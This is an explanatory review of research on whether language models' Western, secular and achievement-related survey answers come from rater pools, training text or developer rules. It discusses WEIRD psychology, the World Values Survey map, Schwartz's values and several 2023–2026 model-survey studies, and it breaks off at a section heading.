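# Do rater pools or training text explain Western, achievement-oriented values in language models?

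## What are WEIRD values and achievement values, and how could a model acquire them?

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are programs trained on a very large body of text to write text of their own. Psychologists and computer scientists have recently given these models the questionnaires that survey researchers give to people, including some about values, and compared their answers with people's. The models often answer like educated Westerners. In *Which Humans?*, Atari, Xue and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT a global values survey and found that the more a country's culture differed from that of the United States, the less GPT's answers matched that country's.

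A model has no nationality or upbringing, so its resemblance to people with Western values must come from its training or from the way researchers put the questions. One explanation is that if the workers whom AI companies pay to judge model answers hold Western values, they may reward answers that express them. Another is that models may pick up these values from their training text, much of which Westerners wrote. People sometimes stretch either explanation to cover a narrower trait, a tendency in models to treat work, productivity and success as the measure of a good life. This assumes that models prize achievement and that educated Westerners do too, and neither is obvious. "Western values" and "achievement" also each cover several things that researchers measure separately, and much confusion comes from treating them as interchangeable.

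### WEIRD societies

In *The Weirdest People in the World?*, Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan (2010) criticized psychologists for generalizing about humans from samples of people in Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies. They cited a count of research subjects in leading journals from six branches of psychology between 2003 and 2007, in which 96% came from Western industrialized countries, which hold 12% of the world's population, and 68% came from the United States alone. Many were undergraduates taking psychology courses. Henrich and colleagues reviewed comparative experiments on visual illusions, fairness, reasoning and self-concept, and argued that WEIRD people are often at the extremes of the human range and so represent the species poorly.

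They deliberately left personal values out of that review because researchers already expected values to vary between societies, so the WEIRD label did not originally describe a particular set of values. Baumard and Sperber (2010), in *Weird people, yes but also weird experiments?*, agreed that the samples were too narrow but suggested that people in different societies may play economic games differently because they interpret the situation differently, not because their psychology is deeply different. A similar doubt applies to any questionnaire that researchers give to a language model.

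Atari and colleagues later described WEIRD populations as more individualistic, independent and trusting of strangers than other populations, and less conforming, less respectful of authority and less loyal to their local groups. This description does not include ambition or hard work. Individualistic people may also place more value on personal success, but that hypothesis needs testing.

### The World Values Survey and its map

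Most comparisons between models and countries use the World Values Survey (WVS), a repeated survey of representative national samples. Interviewers ask adults, mostly in their homes, about religion, family, politics, trust, work and many other topics. The seventh wave ran from mid-2017 to early 2022, and Atari and colleagues had usable answers from 94,278 people in 65 nations.

Many of these answers go together. For instance, people in countries that reject divorce also tend to express strong national pride. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart used factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for a few dimensions behind many correlated answers. He found two dimensions that account for over half of the variation between countries on more than twenty measures of basic values. Inglehart and Welzel report in *Exploring the Unknown* (2005) that the same two dimensions appeared again in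 the 1995–1998 surveys, which covered 23 additional countries. These dimensions are the axes of the Inglehart–Welzel map, on which each country is a point.

The vertical axis of the World Values Survey's cultural map runs from traditional to secular-rational values. At the traditional end, people stress religion, deference to authority, parent–child ties and national pride, and reject abortion, divorce and euthanasia. The horizontal axis runs from survival to self-expression values. At the survival end, people put economic and physical security first and tend to distrust strangers and outsiders. At the self-expression end, they care more about tolerance, well-being and quality of life. The survey association's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) describes the vertical axis as a measure of how large a part religious doctrine plays in a society, and the horizontal axis as a measure of how free people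 are of kinship obligations when they plan their lives.

Rich countries tend to be towards the top right of the map. Inglehart and Welzel found that economic variables alone explain 76% of the variation between countries on the survival/self-expression axis. Wealth explains less of the variation on the other axis, where religious and colonial history matters more. English-speaking countries, particularly the United States, hold more traditional values than their wealth would predict. "Western" values therefore span a range of positions on the map, with Protestant northern Europe in the top right corner and the United States some way below it.

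The most important detail for achievement in Inglehart and Welzel's account is that emphasis on teaching children hard work belongs to the *survival* end of the horizontal axis. People at the self-expression end, where the rich Western countries lie, are more likely to stress imagination and tolerance. A model whose answers put it near Sweden or the Netherlands is therefore away from the countries where people most value hard work in children.

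The map is also poorly suited to measuring achievement values. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023) placed GPT models on it using the ten questions from which the map's makers compute a country's position. These cover happiness, trust, respect for authority, signing petitions, the importance of God, homosexuality, abortion, national pride, a choice between materialist and post-materialist political goals, and a short index of qualities to encourage in children. None of them is about work or success. The closest is the index, which counts a respondent as more traditional for naming obedience and religious faith, and less so for naming independence and determination, according to the question wording in *Inglehart's values*. A model's proximity to Sweden on this map is therefore good evidence about its answers on God and abortion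 but almost no evidence about whether it values achievement.

### Schwartz's ten values

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz built a different instrument, and his has an explicit place for achievement. In Schwartz's *Basic Human Values*, values are broad goals that serve as guiding principles in people's lives, and what matters is how a person ranks them against one another. He distinguishes ten:

- Power: status, and control over people and resources
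- Achievement: "personal success through demonstrating competence according to social standards"
- Hedonism: pleasure for oneself
- Stimulation: excitement, novelty and challenge
- Self-Direction: independent thought and action
- Universalism: tolerance and concern for all people and for nature
- Benevolence: the welfare of the people one is close to
- Tradition: respect for inherited customs and religion
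- Conformity: restraint of impulses that might upset others or break norms
- Security: safety and stability

Schwartz arranges the values in a circle in this order, so Security is next to Power. The closer two values are, the more easily a person can pursue both. Achievement and Power are neighbours because both concern social esteem, though Achievement is about performing well and Power is about holding a dominant position. Benevolence is five places from Achievement, the greatest distance possible in a circle of ten, because Schwartz thinks that pursuing one's own success often gets in the way of helping others who need it. He groups Achievement and Power as self-enhancement and opposes them to Universalism and Benevolence, or self-transcendence. He also opposes openness to change (Self-Direction and Stimulation) to conservation (Security, Conformity and Tradition).

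Schwartz predicts from the circle that if an attitude is most strongly associated with one value, its association with the others should weaken step by step in both directions around the circle. His example is a 2002–2003 survey in which more than 35,000 Europeans said whether gay people should be free to live as they wish. Agreement was associated with Universalism and Hedonism, and disagreement with Tradition and Conformity.

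That result loosely connects the two instruments. Tolerance of homosexuality marks the self-expression end of the Inglehart–Welzel map, and here it was associated with Universalism, a value opposed to Achievement on Schwartz's circle. If the circle holds, I would expect tolerant, self-expressive respondents to care less than average about Achievement. This inference is tentative, because Hedonism, which is next to Achievement on the circle, was also associated with tolerance. Still, nothing in Schwartz's theory implies that people with liberal Western opinions will tend to value Achievement.

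### Scoring the questionnaire

Researchers usually measure these values with the Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ). Each item is a short portrait of a person, such as "It is important to her to have a good time" for Hedonism, and respondents rate how much that person resembles them, from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"). Schwartz (2021), in *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction*, explains that the questions are indirect because people can recognize their values in a comparison with someone else even if they have never put those values into words. The current version has 57 items, three for each of 19 values that divide the same circle more finely. Achievement remains a single value, while Universalism is split into tolerance, concern for equality and care for nature. Schwartz and Cieciuch (2021), in *Measuring the Refined Theory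 of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups*, tested this version on 53,472 people and found that it measured 15 of the 19 values reliably in the vast majority of groups.

Elyoseph and colleagues (2024) describe the scoring in *Assessing the Alignment of Large Language Models With Human Values* and also apply it to models. The researcher averages the three items for a value, then subtracts the respondent's average over all 57 items. The resulting centred score shows how much the respondent cares about that value relative to everything else on the list.

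Suppose a respondent, Anna, rates the three Achievement portraits 5, 5 and 4, an average of 4.67. She rates nearly everything highly, averaging 5.0 over all 57 items, so her centred score is 4.67 − 5.0 = −0.33. Another invented respondent, Ben, rates the same portraits 4, 4 and 3, an average of 3.67. His overall average is only 3.2, so his centred score is 3.67 − 3.2 = +0.47. Ben therefore gives Achievement a higher priority among his values than Anna does, even though he rates it lower.

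Schwartz prefers centred scores for most purposes because people use rating scales differently and because choices in life involve trade-offs between values. In *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?* (2016), Borg and Bardi accept that centring often helps but object to treating a person's overall average as noise. Someone who rates every value highly may live more by values than someone who rates them all low, and centring removes that difference. In his manual, *Coding and analyzing PVQ-RR data* (2016), Schwartz specifies which analyses should use centred scores and which should not.

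The dispute affects how to interpret models' scores, because centred scores across the 19 values must add up to zero, so a high score on one value pushes the others down. Suppose a model raises its ratings on all nine Universalism items by one point and leaves its other ratings, including those for Achievement, unchanged. Its overall average rises by 9/57, about 0.16, and its centred Achievement score falls by the same amount. A model can therefore have a low centred Achievement score because it ranks success below kindness and fairness, even if it still rates success as important.

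### Four things called achievement

Schwartz's Achievement value is the narrowest of the concepts called "achievement." It requires an audience, or at least a social standard, so a person who works long hours out of duty, or writes novels and never shows them to anyone, may not score high on it.

The WVS variables listed in *Towards New Maps of Global Human Values, Based on World Values Survey* include several indicators of work ethic, eleven qualities that a child might learn at home, and seven items modelled on Schwartz's scales. One of the work items is about whether work should always come first, even if that means less spare time. For the child qualities, respondents pick the few they think most important from a list that includes hard work.

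Inglehart used the same list to build an index he called achievement motivation, to help explain why some economies grew faster than others. The index adds the share of a country's respondents who choose thrift and determination and subtracts the share who choose obedience and religious faith, but it does not include hard work. The child-quality index behind the map's vertical axis has the same components, except that it uses independence instead of thrift. A secular country can therefore score high on "achievement motivation" partly because few of its respondents choose religious faith.

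Social psychologists sort much of how people describe themselves and others along two dimensions, agency and communion. Agency covers the pursuit of individual goals (traits such as independent, decisive and capable), and communion covers forming and keeping relationships (warm, loyal, helpful). Achievement is agentic, but so are many pursuits unrelated to success, such as quitting a good job to sail alone round the world.

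One person can score high on some of these and low on others. A museum curator might think for herself, care little what others think of her career, and want her children to be thrifty and determined, but not pick hard work from the list. A devout shopkeeper might be proud of his standing in town, want his children to be hard-working, obedient and religious, and describe himself mostly through his family and congregation.

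| Measure | Curator | Shopkeeper |
|---|---|---|
| Schwartz's Achievement, centred score | −0.9 | +0.5 |
| Hard work as a quality for children | not chosen | chosen |
| Inglehart's index, applied to one person | +2 | −2 |
| Agency in self-description | high | low |

Which of them is "achievement-oriented" depends on which row you read. The same is true of models, since a model that favours agentic words might not score high on Schwartz's Achievement. The worry that models treat achievement as the measure of a good life is broader than any of the four. The WVS work items probably come closest to it, but the map leaves them out.

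### Where text and raters enter training

Developers begin with pretraining, in which they run a very large corpus of web pages, books and other text through a network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). After each prediction, the training procedure adjusts the network's internal numbers so that it would have given the actual next token a slightly higher probability. Nobody grades opinions during pretraining, but the network learns whatever patterns help it predict text, including patterns in what writers praise and what they pass over. Human judgement also plays a part, because engineers decide which texts to keep. Given a question about the good life, the resulting base model may continue with an essay, a forum argument or more questions.

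Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) turns the base model into something like an assistant. Developers collect example prompts with good answers and train the model to reproduce the answers, again token by token. Raters, the people companies hire to write, compare or score answers, write the examples at this stage, though in some projects the developers' own staff or an earlier model writes them.

Next come comparisons. Raters see two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one, and developers use many thousands of such choices to train a reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score *r*. In the usual formula, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

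1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

Raters are equally likely to choose either of two responses with equal scores, and they have about a 73% chance of choosing one that scores a point higher. If they choose advice that praises ambition over advice that praises rest only six times in ten, the reward model will learn to score the ambitious advice about 0.4 points higher, so a slight shared preference leads to consistently higher scores for ambition.

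In preference optimization, developers let the model write answers, score them with the reward model, and adjust the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Researchers often call this reinforcement learning from human feedback. Other methods skip the separate reward model and learn from the comparisons directly. With both approaches, developers normally keep the model close to its starting point. In effect, they maximize *r* − β·*D*, where *r* is the reward, *D* measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those it had after SFT, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalized. With a larger β, the raters' preferences change less of what the model learned from the corpus and the example answers.

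Companies rarely publish enough detail for outsiders to trace a value through these stages. Elyoseph and colleagues complain that each company handles the later stages in its own way, without agreed principles or transparency.

### The rival explanations

According to the rater explanation, the people who compare answers prefer those that fit their own values, the reward model learns this preference, and the finished model reproduces it. This explanation is right only if the raters hold Western, achievement-oriented values, their instructions leave room for those values to affect their choices, and the model did not already have the same values.

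Atari and colleagues conclude that the WEIRD bias in language models is "most likely" due to training data that WEIRD people produced. People outside WEIRD societies are less likely to read and write, to use the internet, or to produce text that AI companies can easily collect. Atari and colleagues cite a United Nations estimate that about 3.6 billion people had no internet access as of 2023, and add that English dominates language technology. Their conclusion is a reasonable guess, but their experiments do not test it, because they questioned finished GPT models, in which the effects of the text and of the raters are already mixed. They themselves urge researchers to ask whose feedback companies use.

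Tao and colleagues, more cautiously, offer three possible reasons why five successive versions of GPT all leaned towards self-expression values: the English wording of the prompts, a skewed corpus, and the values of a development team based in the United States. The versions differed more on the traditional/secular axis. They suggest that human feedback may have pushed GPT-3.5-turbo towards secular values, and that the rule-based reward model OpenAI added for GPT-4 may have pushed that version towards traditional ones. They rightly call this speculation, since OpenAI changed both the training data and the training method between versions and disclosed little about either.

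The rule-based reward model suggests that a model's values could also come from its developers' written instructions for how it should behave, a source often overlooked in the debate over raters and training text. Raters, or another model in their place, apply these instructions when judging answers. If the rules are detailed enough, a rater in Nairobi and a rater in Ohio will mark the same answer as better, and the model will learn the values of whoever wrote the rules.

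A model could also acquire these values from the answers of earlier models. Developers use such answers as training examples, and chatbot text on the web can enter later pretraining corpora. A model might therefore pick up the preferences of raters whom a different company hired years earlier, even if its own developers truthfully report that no such raters worked on it.

In principle, these explanations would lead us to expect different results. If the values come from the corpus, a base model should already show them before any training on ratings. If they come from raters, two groups of raters with different values should produce different models, even with the same base model and instructions. If they come from written rules, rewriting the rules should change the model's values a lot, while replacing the raters should change them little. Copying from other chatbots is harder to test,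 because a base model that shows these values may have learned them from chatbot text in its corpus. Older base models allow a cleaner test because their developers collected the text before chatbots were common. Each comparison also has to be run separately for achievement values, because raters or texts that pass on tolerance of abortion need not pass on a desire for success.

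## Do models answer value surveys like educated Westerners?

The claim that models answer like educated Westerners involves two comparisons, one between countries and one between groups within a country. A model's answers could be closer to Sweden's than to Bulgaria's but no closer to those of Swedish professors than to those of Swedish bus drivers. Most studies since 2023 have compared models only with national averages. The best evidence on education, income and religion dates from August 2026.

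### The first comparisons with countries

Atari and colleagues asked GPT each World Values Survey question 1,000 times, to get about as many answers as the survey collects in a country, and kept 262 variables after cleaning the data. GPT's answers were closest to those of the United States and Uruguay, followed by a cluster that included Canada, Great Britain, Australia, Germany and the Netherlands. Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan were among the farthest.

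Their best-known result is a correlation of −0.70 between a nation's cultural distance from the United States and how closely GPT's answers matched those of its people. They measured the match for each nation by correlating its average answers with GPT's across all the variables. A published measure of cultural distance was available for 49 of the 65 nations. GPT tended to match culturally distant nations less well, and distance accounted for about half of the variation in the match (0.70² = 0.49). A rank-based correlation was −0.72, and the relationship survived a correction for the similarity of countries in the same region.

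Similarity to GPT correlated even more strongly with development. The correlation was 0.85 with both income per person and the United Nations' Human Development Index, and 0.69 with the share of people who use the internet. The countries that are rich, online and culturally close to the United States are largely the same, so these correlations don't show which of those traits matters.

Atari and colleagues also gave GPT two tasks that don't involve giving opinions. In one, GPT chose which two of three things, such as shampoo, hair and beard, belong together. People in WEIRD societies tend to pair hair with beard because both belong to the same category, while people elsewhere more often pair hair with shampoo because shampoo is used on hair. GPT's choices were closest to those of people in the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland. In the other task, GPT listed ways an average person might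 complete the sentence "I am…", and it favoured personal characteristics over family and social roles. Personal characteristics would include "hard-working", but also "athletic" and "lazy", so this result concerns how people describe themselves, not how much they value work.

Tao and colleagues measured distances between models and countries on the Inglehart–Welzel map. GPT-4o was 0.20 units from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan. GPT-3.5-turbo was 0.24 from Sweden and 5.14 from Jordan. GPT-4 was farther from its nearest countries, Australia, Iceland and New Zealand, which were each between 0.86 and 0.98 away.

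Tao and colleagues told each model to answer as "an average human being", a "typical person", a "world citizen" or another near-synonym. If GPT-4o had followed this instruction accurately, it should have ended up near the middle of the map. Instead, the answers resembled northern Europe's across ten wordings of the instruction. GPT-4o's position may reflect a mistaken idea of the average person as much as any view the model would express without the instruction.

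### West, wealth or democracy?

WEIRD combines five traits, and two later studies tried to separate them. In *Whose Values Prevail?*, a 2025 Cognitive Science Society paper, Qi, Papyshev and colleagues scored 64 countries and territories separately on each trait. They measured wealth by national income per person, for instance, and education by average years of schooling. They then asked GPT-3.5 Instruct 47 WVS questions about social values and recorded the probability it assigned to each answer option. They compared these probabilities with each country's answers using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability would have to move, and how far along the answer scale, to turn one distribution into the other.

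Qi and colleagues found that each of the five traits, taken alone, went with a closer match. When they put all five into one regression, only being rich and being Western still predicted a closer match. Being rich had the larger coefficient (−0.47, where negative means a smaller distance), and being Western was barely statistically significant (−0.32, *p* = 0.047). When they told the model which country to answer for, it did relatively well on English-speaking countries and parts of Western Europe and Latin America, but also on East Asia and Russia. This complicates the use of "WEIRD" to mean "Western", because psychologists most often choose Japan and China as the non-WEIRD comparison.

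To look for a cause, Qi and colleagues used national internet statistics as a stand-in for the training data, which they could not access. A country's internet freedom explained part of the link between its wealth and how closely the models' answers matched its people's, while the share of its people online did not. They interpret this as a sign of unbalanced training text, but they concede that companies may also recruit raters from countries with a free internet. The internet statistics therefore cannot show whether training text or rater pools are responsible.

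In *Should LLMs be WEIRD?*, Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia (2025) tested five models on a wider range of WVS questions. For each model, they ranked the countries by how closely the model's answers matched each country's, then used Kendall's tau to compare that ranking with a ranking on each of the five traits. Tau is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated.

| Trait | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama-3 | BLOOM | Qwen |
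|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Western | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Educated | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Rich | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| Industrialized | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.11 |

Every figure is positive, but the pattern is weaker in Qwen, which a Chinese company built, and in BLOOM, a model trained on 46 languages.

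Zhou and colleagues and Qi and colleagues disagree about wealth, which was the best predictor in one study and among the worst in the other. They used different questions, models and statistics, and any of these differences could explain the disagreement. More fundamentally, about 65 countries are too few to separate the effects of five traits that mostly occur together. Neither study's ranking of the traits deserves much confidence, though both support the general tilt toward countries that have them.

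Zhou and colleagues sorted the questions on which GPT-3.5 came closest to WEIRD countries into five themes, which do not include ambition or success: social and moral values, government, social trust, immigration, and security. Asked whether a man is ever justified in beating his wife, the model chose "never", as did 91% of New Zealanders but only 23% of people in Tajikistan. It also answered that immigration strengthens cultural diversity, as did 71% of the Dutch but only 19% of Iraqis, and that it had quite a lot of confidence in the police and the World Health Organization.

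### Comparing models with individual Europeans

National averages cannot show whether models resemble educated people, because every rich country contains many people who left school early. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) therefore compares models with individuals. It uses the European Social Survey, which covered 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel in 2023 and 2024 and recorded their schooling, income, occupation and religion. According to the paper, only Santurkar and colleagues had previously compared models with demographic groups in this way, and only for the United States.

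Wightman and colleagues selected 47 questions. Twenty-one are portraits from a short form of Schwartz's Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ). The rest cover trust, climate change, income differences, gender equality, gay rights, obedience in children and the European Union. Ten commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and DeepSeek, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, answered each question 20 times in English. Wightman and colleagues took each model's most frequent answer to a question as its position.

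Wightman and colleagues scored a person's alignment with a model on each question as 1 minus the gap between the two answers divided by the number of answer options. If a respondent chooses 2 on a five-option question and the model chooses 4, the score is 1 − 2/5 = 0.6. They averaged these scores over all the questions to get the person's alignment with that model. For each group, they then calculated how far its members' average alignment was above or below the average for all respondents, and averaged that difference across the ten models.

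People with more education matched the models better, and people with doctorates scored noticeably higher than people with master's degrees. Scores also rose with income and were higher for people in white-collar jobs than for people in manual ones. People who had grown up with money troubles had lower scores, and unemployed people tended to have low scores. People who were interested in politics or less religious had higher scores.

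Some of the gaps are easier to judge in answer points. If every question had five options, multiplying a difference in alignment by five would give how many answer points closer one group is to the models, on average.

| Groups compared | Difference in alignment | Points on a five-option question |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden and Bulgaria | 0.090 | 0.45 |
| Protestants, and Muslims or Eastern Orthodox Christians | 0.051 | 0.26 |
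| Most and least comfortable on household income | 0.039 | 0.19 |
| Women and men | 0.010 | 0.05 |

People in comfortable households give answers about a fifth of a point closer to the models' than people in struggling households do. Every indicator of higher social class goes with closer agreement, but the differences are too small to predict a person's income from how closely their answers match GPT-5.5's.

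Two findings fit poorly with the idea that models answer like educated city-dwellers. People who live on farms or in the countryside matched the models better than people in any other type of settlement, including big cities. People who spend the least time online matched the models about as well as heavy internet users did, and both groups matched them better than people in between. Wightman and colleagues suggest a reason only for the heavy users, who may have written more of the training text.

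Averaged across the ten models, scores were lower for the youngest and oldest generations than for those in between. But this curve comes from averaging models with different age patterns, and whether a model scores higher with young or old people depends mostly on the model. The study doesn't support the idea that models in general answer like young people.

The largest gap in the study is between countries. People in Scandinavia and central Europe were closest to the models, and people in some Balkan and Baltic countries were farthest away. The spread between countries hardly changed when Wightman and colleagues reweighted each country's respondents so that its mix of education, income, religion and the other characteristics resembled that of the whole sample. For Claude Opus 4.6, for example, the standard deviation of the country averages fell only from 0.0315 to 0.0294. A Bulgarian with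 a degree and a good income is therefore still likely to be farther from the models than a similar Swede.

A person's country alone explained between 7.3% (Mistral Large) and 27.8% (Claude Opus 4.6) of the variation in individuals' agreement with a model, with most models between 15% and 22%. That was at least as much as all 15 social characteristics explained together. Country and social characteristics combined explained between 27.8% (DeepSeek V4) and 42.8% (Claude Opus 4.7), so more than half of the variation remains unexplained for every model.

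When they repeated the exercise with only the 21 Schwartz portraits, country now predicted the answers of the GPT, DeepSeek and Mistral Medium models much less well than social characteristics did. Claude Opus 4.6 was the clear exception. This suggests that much of the national pattern comes from opinions on public questions, such as gay couples' right to adopt, and less from what people say matters to them in their own lives. Achievement is one of these personal values, so the models resemble particular Western countries least in the part of the survey that covers it.

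### Asking a model to answer for another country

Models that lean towards northern Europe by default can give quite different answers when told to respond as someone from another country. When Tao and colleagues told GPT-4o that it was an average person born and living in Jordan, its distance from Jordan's real position fell from 4.10 to 0.36. Across all 107 countries and territories, naming the country cut GPT-4o's average distance from 2.42 to 1.57. The distance fell for 71% of them with GPT-4o and for 81% with GPT-4-turbo.

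When GPT-4o's answers were already close to a country's, naming that country in the prompt moved them further away. Its distance from Finland was 0.20 when it answered as an average human being and 2.43 when it answered as a Finn. For Switzerland, the distance rose from 0.45 to 2.48. The most natural explanation is that naming a country leads the model to exaggerate what is distinctive about that country, but Tao and colleagues did not test this.

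Models' survey answers depend considerably on how the question is asked. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, asked four models 101 WVS questions in 13 combinations of country and language. They compared four kinds of prompt: the bare question in the local language, the question with a note that the user comes from the country, an instruction to answer as a person from there, and a request to predict how such a person would answer. They measured the gap between a model's answer and the real answers on a scale from 0 to 1, using the model's answer to the bare question in English as the baseline. For GPT-5.4, using the local language widened the gap by 0.005. The note about the user narrowed it by 0.007, role play by 0.031 and prediction by 0.073, about a fifth of the original gap. Prediction also worked best for Gemini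 2.5 Flash and Qwen3. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, all three prompts that named the country narrowed the gap by 0.018 or 0.019.

Findings differ on how well models represent other countries' values. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that models' answers for all countries clustered near the middle of nearly every scale and differed markedly from real survey results. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026) tested more recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, on ten WVS indicators for 40 countries. Its title suggests that they are better at placing countries today than at representing change over time. The two studies used different models and scales, so progress between 2025 and 2026 is only one possible reason for the contrast.

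A model's country of origin seems to predict poorly which people it can imitate. Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, asked small models from the United States, Poland and China to answer as people of various ages, sexes and education levels in those three countries. None did best on people from its own country, and the Chinese model did worst of all on Chinese respondents.

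A model that can approximate Jordanian answers when asked for them must have learned something about Jordanian values, so ignorance of other cultures can't fully explain why its default answers resemble those of northern Europeans. An adequate explanation also has to account for how training made those answers the default.

### Can a questionnaire measure a model's values?

All of this assumes that a model's survey answers depend on more than how the questions are asked. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) doubt that assumption in *Randomness, Not Representation*. They tested whether cultural alignment is a property of the model or a product of the test's design, whether agreement with a culture on a few issues predicts agreement on others, and whether prompts can reliably make a model represent a culture. They found that answers shifted with the test's wording and format, and concluded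 that current survey methods have significant limitations and need systematic checks.

Khan and colleagues' criticism counts most against precise claims, such as that GPT-4o is nearer to Finland (a distance of 0.20) than to Andorra (0.21). Coarse differences are more reliable. Tao and colleagues saw no systematic effect across their ten wordings, though they varied only the description of the respondent. Wightman and colleagues repeatedly resampled each model's 20 answers and recalculated the results. The overall alignment scores varied considerably, but the differences between groups and between countries stayed much the same. This checks for chance variation between runs of one prompt, but they did not try other wordings, so it does not fully answer Khan and colleagues.

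The evidence favours Khan and colleagues, who criticize the assumption that agreement on one topic carries over to another. Wightman and colleagues used the same models and respondents throughout, but found one pattern for the whole questionnaire and another for the Schwartz portraits. Inferring a model's attitude to success from its tolerance of divorce relies on the assumption that Khan and colleagues criticize.

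Boelaert, Coavoux and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bias. How Do Generative Language Models Answer Opinion Polls?*, go further and doubt that models resemble any group of people. They found that models' answers to each opinion question varied very little and were strongly biased, and that the direction of the bias changed at random from one topic to the next. So a model might agree with Swedes about religion but with no particular group about taxes. They call this pattern machine bias, to distinguish it from a bias towards some social group.

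Several results support them. Wightman and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 gave the same answer every time to 77% of the European Social Survey questions they asked it, whereas real Swedes disagree with one another. Atari and colleagues argue that GPT resembles WEIRD populations, but even they found it outside the human range on two of the main dimensions in their data. A comparison of 106 models, covered in the next section, places them outside every country's range.

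The overall scores in Wightman and colleagues' study also look worse when compared with a simple baseline. GPT-5.5's average alignment with Europeans was 0.58 on the questions that all ten models answered. A program that always picked the middle option would probably score higher. On a five-option question, it would never be more than two points from anyone's answer, so it could not score below 1 − 2/5 = 0.6. The minimum is a little lower on the survey's longer scales, but most people do not choose the extremes. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest score, 0.75, and Wightman and colleagues report that it tends to choose middle options. A model can therefore score high by avoiding taking sides, without sharing people's values.

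The resemblance to educated Westerners may still be real, since models' answers can be closer to theirs than to other people's and still be far from both. If the bias in models' answers were random across topics, averaging over more than 40 questions should leave little difference in how closely models match rich and poor people, or Swedes and Bulgarians. Wightman and colleagues found such differences in nearly every model, and they followed a similar pattern. They also calculated the scores of a hypothetical model that always picks the middle answer, and found that differences in people's tendency to choose extreme answers could not explain the main results. However, several of the ten models give much the same answers, so their results are not ten independent pieces of evidence. Wightman and colleagues also suggest that a few questions on gay rights and the role of women may account for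 much of the gap between religious and secular respondents.

Another worry is that models have already seen the survey in training. The WVS has run for decades, and the web contains its questions, its published results and many papers about giving it to language models. Wightman and colleagues chose the European Social Survey partly for this reason. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) repeated a WVS comparison with questions from the International Social Survey Programme and found the same main inequalities. Those surveys are public too, so switching to them reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. But a model that had memorized the WVS would have memorized Ethiopians' answers as well as Canadians', so memorization alone can't explain why it gives the Canadian ones when the prompt names no country.

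Refusals also distort the sample of questions. In Wightman and colleagues' study, Claude Opus 4.7 refused or gave an unusable answer in 21% of cases, while Mistral Large did so in less than 1%. To compare all ten models equally, Wightman and colleagues dropped eight questions that at least one model never answered. Most of these were about controversial topics or particular institutions. They included questions about where respondents place themselves between left and right and how often women exaggerate claims of sexual harassment. Qi and colleagues used the older GPT-3.5 Instruct partly because GPT-4 refused too often. Studies of this kind therefore underrepresent the questions on which developers have trained their models to be careful. This probably has little effect on the results for achievement, since few developers would train a model to avoid saying that success is important.

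If models seem Western only because researchers prompt them in English, prompting them in another language should bring their answers closer to those of its speakers. Wedgwood and colleagues found this only for Gemini, and the improvement was small (0.012 on their scale). Qwen3's answers moved further away, by 0.034. Czolgowski and Iyasele describe a larger study by Liu, Kaneko and Chu, who tested seven models in eight languages and found that matching the language to the country modestly improved the fit. The models' answers still fit the United States, Chile and Northern Ireland best. English prompts therefore explain at most a small part of the Western tilt.

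The tilt matters to users mainly if it also appears in ordinary conversation. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) tested this with ten personal dilemmas, ten countries and seven languages, collecting 840 pieces of advice from three recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. All three gave more individualist advice than the WVS answers of the countries concerned would suggest. The gap was widest for Nigeria and reversed only for Japan, where the advice was more traditional than present-day Japanese opinion. Using the local language made Claude's advice less individualist and Gemini's more so, and made no difference to GPT-5.4's. The individualist tilt was strongest in dilemmas about marriage and gender roles, but in dilemmas about authority at work the advice tilted towards collectivism.

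### What the resemblance covers

It is well established that models' answers to broad value surveys are closer to those of Western, secular, educated and financially comfortable people than to those of other groups. This tilt appears in models from several companies and on more than one survey, both when comparing countries and when comparing groups within a country. The closeness is relative, so the models' answers may still be far from those of every group.

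These studies contain very little about achievement. The European Social Survey includes two portraits of it, one of a person who wants to show her abilities and be admired, and one of a person for whom being very successful is important. Wightman and colleagues combine these two with all the other questions. If a model rated both portraits a full point higher or lower, anyone's alignment score would change by less than 0.01, so a model could rate achievement very differently from educated Swedes and still seem closest to them. Wedgwood and colleagues come nearest to the subject, with questions about putting work first and about material security. Naming a country brought models' answers to these questions noticeably closer to those of its people. The models' default answers about work must therefore have differed from those of at least some of the 13 populations, but the closer fit does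 not show whether the models had rated work too high or too low.

Nor can any of these comparisons identify a cause, since the researchers questioned only finished models.

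## Do models score high on achievement?

Raters or training text can explain achievement-oriented values in language models only if the models have them. Three studies test this most directly because they scored models on Schwartz's Achievement value, which covers only success by social standards. In two of them, Achievement was a low priority for nearly every model. In the third, the newest and largest, it was among the top three values for half of the models listed. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the studies counted as Achievement.

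### Schwartz's questionnaire in 2023

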